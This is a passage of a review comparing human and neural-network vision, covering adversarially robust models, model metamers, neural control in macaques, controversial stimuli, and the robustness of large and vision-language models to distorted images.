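If a robust model relies on the same features as people, an attack on the model should also change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used four versions of ResNet-50 to alter photographs, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at different budgets.

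Their budgets limit the total size of the change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, rather than the change to each pixel value. Borji's attack uses the same measure, which is calculated here over 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The robust models had trained with budgets of 1, 3 and 10, and the main results come from attacks with a budget of 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over a picture would move each value by about 20/255, which people can see. But people can still recognise the object under random noise of the same size, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

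The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The researchers used each person's errors on plain circles and triangles to correct for random button presses.

In one experiment, the attack only had to move the model away from the correct category. When pictures were altered using the model trained at a budget of 3, people failed to name the original category in about 90% of their answers. Pictures altered using the ordinary model had very little effect on people, even at the same budget.

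In another experiment, the attack altered pictures toward a particular category, for instance from dog to crab. People chose the intended category about 60% of the time when the altered pictures came from the models trained at budgets of 3 or 10, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The ordinary model's pictures had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category at the same budget. The 60% result is better evidence of shared features than the 90% figure, because a change that merely hid the dog would cause errors without making people answer "crab".

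The method also worked on other starting pictures. People chose the intended category 51% of the time for pictures of the same nine categories from a different source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise, although some of the pictures made from noise were not convincing.

People were still less sensitive to the changes than the models. Nobody can attack a brain directly, so the researchers compared people with a second network that had the same design and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. To make errors at the same rate, people typically needed changes about twice as large as this network did.

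More adversarial training did not always help. The model trained at a budget of 10 changed people's answers less efficiently than the one trained at 3. Models trained with a limit on each pixel value, called an ℓ∞ limit, had significantly weaker targeted effects on people than those trained with another type of limit.

A person who answers "crab" here is probably reporting something visible in the altered picture, unlike an ordinary network that misclassifies the panda. The experiment shows that changes that strongly affect a robust model's answers often affect people's answers too. As with small perturbations, though, this result could occur even if people and the model rely on only some of the same features.

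### What the model ignores

Model metamers are images made to produce nearly the same activations in a model as a natural image, and researchers use them to test what information the model discards. Feather and colleagues matched metamers to natural images at the latest stages of ordinary networks, and people classified these metamers little better than chance. Each experiment had about 20 participants, who chose among 16 categories.

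Adversarial training made the metamers from all five robust vision models in the main comparison significantly more recognisable to people. People still recognised metamers from the models' late stages less well than natural photographs, and having only 16 categories to choose from probably inflated their scores.

The researchers tried simpler ways to produce the same improvement. Training on random changes of the same size did not produce it, and neither did training on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. Forcing an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth made them more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. Something about training on attacks therefore changes which information a network discards.

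However, more robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

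Two modified versions of AlexNet provide clearer evidence that robustness is not what makes metamers recognisable. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and had noise added to their responses during training. Both resisted attacks better than the standard AlexNet, and about as well as each other, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more easily.

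### Controlling neurons in monkeys

Researchers can also use images to test whether individual parts of the visual system respond to a model's features. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-responsive areas of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in two macaques. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version.

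For each recording site, the researchers used responses to 800 photographs to fit a formula that predicts firing from a network's internal activity. The two networks' formulas predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For the five most reliable sites, the researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs. Each photograph had 11 versions, intended to lower, maintain or raise firing by set amounts. The monkey saw the altered photographs the next day.

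The average correlation between intended and recorded firing was 0.855 in one monkey and 0.711 in the other with the robust network, compared with 0.470 and 0.308 with the ordinary network. The robust network's changes seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's changes affected textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

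A larger experiment, described by Wang (2025) in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, supports this result. It used ten networks and recordings from five macaques, covering two earlier visual areas as well as the inferotemporal cortex. An adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer consistently changed firing as intended, and the correlation exceeded 0.8 at some sites. Prince and colleagues reported on neural control again in a 2026 preprint, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*. According to Reznik and colleagues, the preprint found stronger control with adversarially trained models than with others.

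It may seem odd that two networks can predict neurons equally well but differ so much in controlling them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation based on a simple linear formula:

predicted firing = w · x

Here x is a list of an image's features and w is the list of weights the formula gives them. Suppose one feature varies across natural photographs with a standard deviation of 10 and another with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both weights are wrong by 1, the first error typically changes the prediction by 10 and the second by only 0.1. A formula can therefore predict firing well even if its weight on the second feature is badly wrong. But altering an image to raise the predicted firing changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the wrong weight now has a large effect on the image.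 Fine detail, like the second feature, varies little across natural photographs, which would explain why networks that fail to control neurons tend to produce finely detailed changes.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a model that predicts brain responses. An imperceptible change to a photograph could drastically alter the response that a standard CLIP network predicted in each of three brain regions.

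These experiments are good evidence that adversarial training gives networks features closer to those of the primate visual system. But firing at a few sites in a monkey's brain is only indirect evidence of how a person would choose between "lion" and "race car". A model could control every recorded site fairly well and still classify images differently from people.

### When models give conflicting answers

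Controversial stimuli test the categories directly, because two models assign different labels to the same picture. Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Two were adversarially trained, one with an ℓ∞ limit on perturbation size and the other with an ℓ2 limit.

Some of the other models were generative, meaning they classify an image by how well it fits what they have learned about images of each digit. At the time, the best-known model to do this with deep networks was Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which has a separate network for each of the ten digits. It chooses the digit whose network best accounts for the image.

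Thirty people rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test digits, using a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings for an image did not have to add up to 100%, so participants could reject every digit, unlike in the forced-choice experiments on fooling images. The models could also reject every digit, because Golan and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate probability for each digit. A model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings.

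Images that two ordinary classifiers labeled differently usually looked meaningless, and people's ratings supported neither model. Training an ordinary classifier on diverse pictures without digits did not prevent this. When one of the two models was the ℓ2-trained model, the images contained traces of digits, and people tended to see the digit that this model output.

ABS predicted people's ratings best. A simpler generative model, a model that reconstructs the image, and the ℓ2-trained model came next. The other models, including the ℓ∞-trained one, did significantly worse. Ten ordinary networks, one for each digit, showed no such gain, so having a separate network for each digit did not explain the success of ABS. On the ordinary test digits, however, ABS predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary classifiers did.

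Golan and colleagues then compared seven models on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Two groups of 30 people rated different sets of controversial images. Each person saw 420 of these and 60 ordinary photographs. The Joint Energy Model (JEM), which learns both to classify images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur, predicted their ratings best overall. The two adversarially trained models came second, ahead of the ordinary classifiers.

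JEM's lead over the adversarially trained models came from the ordinary photographs. On the controversial images alone, the difference was not significant. JEM used the same basic network as one of the ordinary classifiers it beat, but it also adjusted each picture 20 times before answering, so its training may not explain the whole improvement. The best predictor on ordinary photographs was an ordinary network that had first trained on ImageNet.

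Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training seems to bring models closer to people's judgments of controversial images, but no model reached even the lower bound of the human noise ceiling in either experiment.

However, many of the images that two robust models classified differently were unrecognisable, and there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained only to tell dogs from ships to respond to a meaningless pattern as people do.

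### Pictures that split robust models

Reznik and colleagues therefore built controversial stimuli with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN turns a list of 128 random numbers and a category label into a picture. They searched for lists whose pictures would make two robust classifiers disagree, and let the search mix the two categories in question. All the resulting images contained something resembling an object, though not all looked natural.

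The classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All had trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For a pair of models and a pair of categories A and B, the search minimised:

L = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the probability that one model gives A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the other gives B, with both probabilities taken over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If both are 0.9, the loss is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, the loss is about 2.31, so the search favours pictures on which both models are confident.

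In each of up to 500 rounds, the search method, CMA-ES, draws 22 candidates, scores the pictures they produce and shifts its next draws towards the better ones. It uses only the models' outputs, so a defence that makes a model's gradients misleading does not keep the search from detecting the model's weaknesses.

The categories were four animals (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Four models make six pairs, and there are 56 ways to give the two models in a pair different categories. The researchers ran eight searches for each of the 336 combinations, plus extra searches where needed, and kept the three most controversial pictures from each combination, for a total of 1,008 images.

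Sixty people each judged 168 images, giving 10,080 judgments, ten per image. For each image, they chose between the two categories used to make it and described their choice as certain, hesitating or a guess. They had no time limit and did not know that the labels came from conflicting models.

The first analysis compared each model's answers with people's choices on images designed to make that model disagree with another. ResNet-101 matched people's choices 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%, all consistent with the 50% expected from guessing. The majority vote of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, depending on which model's images were used.

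Ambiguous pictures do not explain the models' low agreement with people. When all ten people chose the same category, the models still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When individual participants said they were certain, the models matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time. Other people's majority vote predicted at least 92.6% of those choices.

### Giving credit for confidence

Counting matches does not distinguish a model that scores "lion" slightly above the other category from one that scores it far above. Reznik and colleagues therefore also used signed-rank cosine similarity (SRCS). Each participant's answer is a number from 1 (a guess) to 3 (certain), with a plus sign for one category and a minus sign for the other. The model's answer is the difference between its scores for the two categories, signed the same way.

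For the person and the model separately, the method ranks the sizes of these numbers from smallest to largest, averaging the ranks of ties, and then restores the signs. If r is the person's signed rank on a trial and m is the model's, the score over n trials is:

SRCS = Σ(m × r) / (1² + 2² + … + n²)

Suppose a person's signed ranks on three pictures are +3, −1 and +2, and a model's are +3, −2 and −1. The signs differ only on the last picture, where the model is least confident, and the score is (9 + 2 − 2) / 14, or about 0.64. If the model's ranks were instead +1, −2 and −3, the signs would still differ only on the last picture, but the model would be most confident there. The score would then be (3 + 2 − 6) / 14, or about −0.07.

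On the images designed to make the four models disagree, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148, ResNet-101 0.102, Swin-L 0.074 and ViT-B 0.021. Only the two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101, scored significantly above zero, so they were evidently somewhat less confident when people disagreed with them. But the models did not differ significantly from one another, so these scores do not show that convolutional networks are closer to people than transformers are. All four models scored far below predictions based on other people's responses.

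### Did the design force a score of 50%?

Part of this result, the 50% average, follows from how the researchers made the images. Each image makes two models give opposite answers, and a participant can choose only one. Every choice therefore matches exactly one of the two models, so their rates of agreement with participants must average 50%. Each of the four models was used for the same number of images, so the average across all four must also be 50%.

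But an individual model could have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues ran simulations in which people chose according to one model's preferences, with enough random variation to reproduce the disagreement between real participants. Each of the four models matched between 85.5% and 87.9% of the choices simulated from its own preferences.

A model that matched people would have lowered the other models' scores. If ResNet-101 had matched 86% of choices on its images, each of the other three models would have matched only 14% on the images it shared with ResNet-101. With an average of 50% on the rest, their overall scores would have been about 38%. In fact, people's choices split no more unevenly than 57.9% to 42.1% between any two models, and none of the six splits differed significantly from an equal one.

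The simulation shows that a model could have passed, but the 50% figure does not measure how far the models are from people in general. Four models that were all fairly close to people would also score about 50% each if none was closer than the others, because the search looks only for pictures on which the models disagree. The result does show that all four models make many confident errors that a search can find, even on pictures that people classify unanimously. It is weak evidence of how often such pictures would turn up without a search.

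The comparison also favors people as predictors of one another's responses. The images were designed to expose each model's weaknesses, but nobody can target an individual participant's brain in the same way. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that people may have individual weaknesses too, which experiments have not found for this reason.

### Models that the images did not target

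A model that had no part in making the images could agree with people about every one, so testing such models removes this problem. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of their four models on images made with pairs of the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. That was above chance but significantly below the agreement between people and the majority vote of others.

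The researchers then tested 17 other robust ImageNet models. They took the 24 highest-ranked models in the relevant part of RobustBench in February 2025 and removed seven that were the same as, or closely related to, the models used to make the images. The 17 models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants who judged the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average, which is 14.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

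Guessing gives 50% agreement, so the models' above-chance agreement with people was a little over half of that between people. The gap remained when the comparison included confidence as well as category. The models' SRCS ranged from 0.278 to 0.516, below the human noise ceiling of 0.736 to 0.791.

These figures are the better evidence of a general gap between robust models and people, but they come from unusual pictures. Two robust models had to classify each image differently, and a model similar to one of them would tend to make the same errors. Models would presumably agree with people more often on ordinary photographs. However, participants saw the same unusual pictures and agreed with one another much more often than the models agreed with them.

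The 17 models also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. They therefore did not share their own way of classifying these images, and much of their mismatch with people must come from errors specific to individual models.

Feather and colleagues found the same kind of peculiarity in metamers. People could usually recognise a model's metamers if other models could. Wang and colleagues report a similar result with neurons. Some models that cannot produce effective images can still predict which images from other models will be effective. In all three kinds of experiment, a model does worst on images optimised using its own responses, because the optimisation can exploit its particular errors.

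Models that were more accurate under attack did not agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues tested whether two measures of agreement correlated with a model's number of parameters, its accuracy on clean photographs or its accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.312 to 0.147, and none was significant. With only 17 models, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to reach significance, even without correcting for multiple tests. The data are good evidence that accuracy under attack is not a dependable measure of agreement, but they cannot rule out a modest relationship.

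These results also cannot show whether adversarial training improved agreement with people, because all 21 models were robust. An ordinary classifier might have matched people even less often on the same pictures. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Golan and colleagues is more informative because its adversarially trained models predicted people's judgments better than its ordinary classifiers did.

### Can both sets of findings be right?

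Robust models can respond to many of the same features as people but place the boundaries between categories differently. For example, a series of pictures might turn a cat into a dog in 100 steps, with one model starting to answer "dog" at step 30, another at step 45 and a person at step 60. Changing the picture all the way to step 100 changes everyone's answer, so an experiment that makes large enough changes will show that people and models respond to the same features. But at step 40 the two models disagree with each other, and at step 50 both disagree with the person.

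This fits the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that people need about twice as large a change as a robust network does. The experiment that gave the strongest evidence for shared features also found that people and models switch categories at different points.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from ordinary photographs. Adversarial training requires a model's answers to be stable only within a small distance of its training images, and the generator's images can be much farther away. Robust models may therefore resemble people near natural photographs and differ from them farther away.

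Distance probably matters, but it cannot explain everything. The budget of 30 that changed people's answers was ten times the budget used to train the most effective model. The same method also worked when it started from random noise. Feather and colleagues started their metamers from noise too, and adversarial training made those easier for people to recognise. Evidently, some features that robust models share with people remain useful in images far from any photograph.

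The goal of the optimisation also matters. A targeted attack keeps adding evidence for one category, so the final picture often contains features that people recognise. A search for controversial stimuli rewards pictures on which two models confidently disagree, so it looks for places where the models' boundaries differ, while a targeted attack can succeed by moving far past all of those places.

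The experiments also differed in how their robust models were trained. ℓ2-trained networks produced the strongest effects on people, and ℓ∞-trained ones produced weaker targeted effects. On MNIST, the ℓ2-trained model also predicted people better than the ℓ∞-trained one. All 21 models in the newest study were ℓ∞-trained, so an ℓ2-trained model might agree with people more often on the same 1,008 pictures. However, the ℓ2-trained models in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments still fell short of the human noise ceiling.

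## Have larger, multimodal or more human-like models closed the gap?

Since researchers discovered adversarial images, networks have changed in other ways besides adversarial training. Some now learn from hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet contains. Others learn from text as well as images, or score well on tests of similarity to the primate brain. The best of these models recognize objects in many kinds of distorted photographs at least as accurately as people do. But they still make different errors from people, and small perturbations still fool the vision-language models in the most recent tests.

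Much of the evidence comes from distortions such as blur and noise rather than attacks. Noise changes a picture arbitrarily, while an attack searches for the change that harms a particular model most, so a network can classify nearly every noisy picture correctly and still fail under attack. But a model that matched people in general would also match them on distorted pictures, so a mismatch there is enough to rule it out. Moderate distortions also suit measurements of error consistency, which require both people and models to make errors.

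### Training on more images

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 judgments from 90 people on 17 sets of altered photographs and compared them with the answers of 52 models. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures, and photographs with several levels of noise, blur or reduced contrast. Nearly half of the models were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, while the two with the most training data had learned from 940 million images.

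More training data improved accuracy more than any change in design. Averaged over the 17 sets, a vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, was far more accurate than they were. People saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time. Still, the long-standing gap in accuracy on distorted pictures had largely closed.

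Error consistency improved less. On 12 of the 17 sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation, the more accurate models' errors were no more consistent with people's than the less accurate models' errors were. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. On sketches, a few models trained on very large collections, such as CLIP, made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks.

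The models were also more accurate than people on the 12 sets. A difference in accuracy limits error consistency, whichever side is ahead. A model that overtakes people on a distortion therefore becomes less like them on this measure, even if the extra pictures it gets right are ones people nearly recognised. This may explain some of the remaining gap on those sets.

CLIP had the best combination of scores, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data alone did not seem to explain it, because Noisy Student was trained on a similar number of images and had poor error consistency. They also used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust to distortions than an ordinary one. Learning from captions was not sufficient either, since a ResNet-50 trained in the same way as CLIP did badly on the altered pictures. CLIP's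 advantage seems to depend on combining caption training with a transformer.

A network's training data may matter more than its design. Two quite different networks trained on the same photographs made more similar errors than two networks of the same design trained on different photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on the background that usually accompanies an object. A more flexible network can still use those shortcuts, so changing the design alone would not necessarily make its errors more like people's.

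The tests also included five versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. Networks with more of this training handled distortions worse, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. Yet these networks relied on shape more than nearly all the other networks did, which made them more like people in that respect. Training a network to resist small perturbations can thus make it more fragile under other changes, and testing it on distorted images can't replace testing it on adversarial ones.

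### Placing distortions on one scale

Comparing models across distortions is hard because blur and noise settings have no common unit. A model may look more human under blur than under noise only because the experimenters chose a milder blur. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues addressed this by placing 14 of the 17 image sets on one scale of how difficult they are for people. They used the human answers from 2021 and collected no new ones.

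They first convert each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), because accuracies near 100% are otherwise squeezed together. The difficulty of a distortion at one strength is then:

Δ = (l̄_d − l̄_ud) / s_ud

Here l̄_d is people's average logit on the distorted pictures, l̄_ud is their average on undistorted ones, and s_ud is the standard deviation of the undistorted logits. A Δ of zero means the distortion had no effect on average accuracy, and more negative values mean harder pictures. Undistorted pictures had an average logit of 2.14 (about 89% correct) and a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 75% on a distortion, the average logit would be 1.10 and Δ would be about −3.7. At 50% correct, Δ would be about −7.6, and guessing among sixteen categories would give about −17.

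A clustering method divided the distortions into four regimes. The reference regime contains undistorted pictures and very mild distortions. People's accuracy falls moderately in the near regime, much further in the far regime, and to chance in the extreme regime. Their confusions between categories were more alike within a level of difficulty than within a type of distortion, which is a good reason not to average a model's score over all strengths of noise.

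The 31 models included 13 convolutional networks, nine models classed as vision transformers and nine vision-language models. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, not the chat models most people now associate with the term. Xu and colleagues measured each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people relative to the agreement between people, averaged the two measures, and ranked the models in the near and far regimes.

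Vision-language models did well in both regimes. In the near regime, where pictures are mildly distorted, they and the convolutional networks were significantly closer to people than the transformers were. In the far regime, where pictures are badly distorted, the vision-language models and the transformers were significantly closer to people than the convolutional networks were. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract agrees with these results.

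The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell steeply, approaching zero under heavy blur and heavy noise. At that point, they and people got the same pictures right or wrong hardly more often than chance would produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that these networks depend on fine texture, which often goes together with shape in a clear picture but disappears when the picture is badly damaged. Transformers showed the opposite pattern. They were often more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but their errors on mildly distorted ones were less like people's.

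This comparison cannot show that language makes vision more human, because the vision-language models differed from the rest in the amount and kind of pictures they had trained on as well as in their use of text. All of the convolutional networks and most of the transformers had trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models had trained on far larger collections. The transformer group also contains EfficientNet, a convolutional network. Xu and colleagues leave open whether design or training causes the differences between groups.

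The human data are also limited, because only four people judged each distortion at each strength. Few conditions fell in the far regime, so its boundaries are uncertain. These weaknesses affect the ranking of the models more than the main result, that even the top-ranking vision-language models fell well short of human agreement.

### Accuracy and the visual brain

For years after 2012, networks that classified photographs more accurately also tended to better predict activity in the primate visual system. Many researchers hoped that engineering progress would produce better models of vision as a by-product. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship no longer holds on three tests.

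The first test is part of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from monkeys and how well its answers resemble people's. The best predictions of neurons' responses in the inferotemporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the predictions explained about half of the variation. Networks with higher accuracy predicted the responses less well.

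The second test compared hundreds of publicly available networks with neural recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural pictures. Of these networks, 111 classified photographs about as accurately as people, and four did better. As classification accuracy increased, prediction of neural activity first improved and then worsened. EVA-02 (2023), one of the four networks that outperformed people, predicted neural activity no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

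The third test used data from an online game called ClickMe, in which players marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest, explaining about half of the variation in the players' marks. Agreement dropped sharply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or watermarks that people ignored.

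The adversarially trained network's success fits the evidence that such training makes a network's features more like people's. But the comparison may favour such networks, because the maps come from the gradient of the network's answer with respect to the pixels, and adversarial training is known to make that gradient look more like a recognisable object. A network could have a cleaner gradient without using the same parts of the picture as a person to classify it.

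The neural results also need caution. The reported trends follow the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy, so relatively few networks determine where the trends change direction. The most accurate networks differ from older ones in size, data and design all at once, and the researchers found no single design choice that explained the differences among them. Predicting neural activity is a limited measure, because two networks can predict it equally well but differ greatly in how well they can be used to control it.

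These results and the sketch and silhouette results of 2021, where more accurate models made more humanlike errors, can both be right. Error comparisons use only the final answers, and two systems can give similar answers while using different parts of a picture. None of the three tests used attacked images, so the decline does not show that newer networks are easier to fool, but it does remove a reason to expect the mismatch to disappear as accuracy improves. Linsley and colleagues argue that further progress will require training designed around biological vision, including training on human data.

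### Whether humanlike networks resist attacks

If people ignore small perturbations, a network that resembles people should too. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 networks from Brain-Score. Each network had scores on 106 benchmarks, which the researchers divided into three kinds: prediction of brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour, and performance on engineering tasks such as classifying distorted pictures. They then attacked every network with AutoAttack, limiting perturbations to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

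These budgets are smaller than the usual 4/255 or 8/255, because larger ones would have reduced the accuracy of many undefended networks to nearly zero and hidden the differences between them. The small budgets also make robust accuracy a reasonable proxy for human performance. In the bird experiment by Redgrave and Czajka, people almost never noticed a change of 1/255, so a network that matched people would classify the attacked pictures much as it did the clean ones.

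Average resemblance to the brain predicted robust accuracy at all three budgets, but explained at most 13% of the variation between networks (a correlation of about 0.36). Average resemblance to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget (about 0.27) and had no significant relationship with robust accuracy at the other two. The engineering benchmarks explained the most, up to 27% (about 0.52), but their relationship was significant only at the two smaller budgets. A network's average resemblance to humans is therefore a weak guide to whether an attack will fool it.

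Some individual behavioural benchmarks even correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so networks with more humanlike scores tended to be easier to fool. One possible reason is that some behavioural benchmarks use distorted pictures, and in the 2021 tests adversarial training made networks more robust to attacks but worse on such pictures. Averaging the benchmarks would then combine scores that rise with robustness and scores that fall with it.

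A few benchmarks predicted robust accuracy much better than the averages did. Two measured how well a network predicts the responses of early visual areas to natural textures. Others used pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects, and networks scored higher if they chose the shape. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these benchmarks as measuring sensitivity to texture, which can be confusing because networks that preferred shape in the conflicting pictures tended to be more robust.

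Those links are worth following up, but the researchers calculated 318 correlations, one for each benchmark at each budget. Even if no benchmark were related to robust accuracy, about 16 of the correlations would pass the usual 5% significance test. The correlations also do not show that making a network prefer shape would protect it. Adversarial training changes both shape preference and robustness, so a network could acquire them together without either causing the other.

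The study also casts some doubt on earlier evidence that copying the brain protects a network. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks with a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of these networks, since the front end interferes with the gradients that many attacks need. That is plausible, but a failed attack leaves the true robustness unknown, and measuring it would require an attack designed to work despite the front end.

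### People and models on the same kinds of altered picture

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent coloured shapes, in the style of CAPTCHAs. The researchers call these masks attacks, but they did not optimise them for a particular picture or model. There was still some adversarial selection, because the mask they chose for the human test had been especially good at misleading some of the models.

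Six people classified 25 pictures at each of four mask opacities, choosing among ten categories without a time limit. They averaged more than 93% correct at every opacity. An ordinary ResNet-50 did much worse even under the faintest mask. A vision transformer and a version of CLIP held up at first, then dropped sharply as the mask became more opaque. DINOv2, trained without labels on 142 million selected images, came close to people, as did a ResNet-50 trained on similar masks.

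At the highest opacity, the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues describe these as pictures that people identify correctly, but the experiment cannot show that, because the models classified the whole image collection while people saw only 25 pictures per level. People might also have misclassified some of the pictures that the models got wrong. The figures support a difference in average accuracy of at least six percentage points at that opacity, but they don't show whether people and models failed on the same pictures.

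The ResNet-50 trained on masks also shows that a model can close a measured gap without becoming more like people in general. Training brought it close to human accuracy on the alteration it had practised. Networks trained this way coped with new shapes and arrangements, but they did much less well with new colours, losing part of the improvement. A person who can see a fox through red and green diamonds can presumably see it through blue and yellow ones.

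The same study measured the effect of scale on 36 models, using several kinds of masks, distortions and style changes. Models with ten times as many parameters misread about 13 percentage points fewer of the pictures they had classified correctly before alteration. Models with ten times as much training data misread only about 3 points fewer. Larger models usually train on more data, and when the researchers separated the two effects, the effect of data fell to about half a point while the effect of size remained at about 12.5 points. The most resistant model, the largest DINOv2, still misread about 10% of the pictures.

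This differs from the 2021 finding that data mattered most, but the earlier study measured accuracy on a different mixture of alterations. It included models with up to 940 million training images, while this one went up to 22 billion. Neither study varied data and size independently in a controlled experiment. Both found that larger-scale training tends to make models more resistant to alterations that nobody has optimised against them.

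That trend did not hold for the language part of vision-language models. *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models* (Basoc, Cosma and Radoi, 2026) split the colours of a photograph into fine stripes or small squares. One version replaces each patch with narrow red, green and blue bars whose lengths depend on how much of each colour the patch contained. From a distance, the eye blends the bars and the original picture reappears. The pixel values change greatly, but people can usually still tell what the picture shows.

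The researchers tested nine open vision-language models that answer in text, three sizes each from the Gemma, LLaVA and Qwen families. The models were nearly perfect on clean photographs of 19 kinds of animal, but even the mildest versions of the alteration reduced their accuracy to around 50%. Some answers no longer fitted the question. When asked who had painted an altered artwork, one LLaVA model replied that the artist was a dog.

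Sixty-one students viewed animal pictures altered at three strengths, for three seconds each, and chose the animal from a list. They were much more accurate than the nine models taken together, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the alterations got stronger. They also agreed well with one another, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.748, so most people evidently still saw the same animal in each picture.

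This is good evidence that these models lose information that people keep. It doesn't show how far the best model was from people, because the comparison pools all nine models and the model families differed considerably. It also doesn't compare errors image by image, though that should be possible because Basoc and colleagues are releasing the human answers with the images. The scoring was also strict, since a model's answer counted only if it contained the exact name of the correct class.

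Larger models within a family did little better than smaller ones, perhaps because the extra parameters were in the wrong part of the model. A model of this type has an encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that turns those numbers into an answer. The Gemma models all used the same 400-million-parameter encoder, while the language model grew several times larger. If the encoder's output lacks the information needed to identify the animal, a better language model cannot restore it. The result therefore shows that enlarging the language model did little to help, but not whether a larger or differently trained encoder would.

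Part of the gap may also come from the eye rather than from what people know about animals. Basoc and colleagues shrank the altered pictures to an eighth of their size and enlarged them again, which blurs fine stripes much as squinting does. At one of the stronger settings, this improved a Gemma model's accuracy by more than 30%. Blurring hardly helped with another version of the alteration, in which several coloured stripes run side by side, so it is only part of the explanation. But given Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, a fair comparison would still have to allow for it.

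A model that could process images itself might apply such a blur when needed. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-5-mini a tool for running code, first making it optional and then requiring its use. Neither improved the model's accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model does not detect when its perception is unreliable. That cannot be the whole explanation, because requiring the tool did not help, so the model evidently also failed to find a useful way to process the images. No people took part in this test.

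A newer study, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared people with about 200 models on pictures without colour or detail, according to the German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova. The pictures showed objects such as a butterfly or a cat as black silhouettes, or as outlines filled with many small crosses. The models recognised the objects much less often than people did, and sometimes described the filled outlines as a crossword puzzle or chain mail. According to the station's report, the researchers conclude that people rely on overall shape and models mainly on typical surface patterns.

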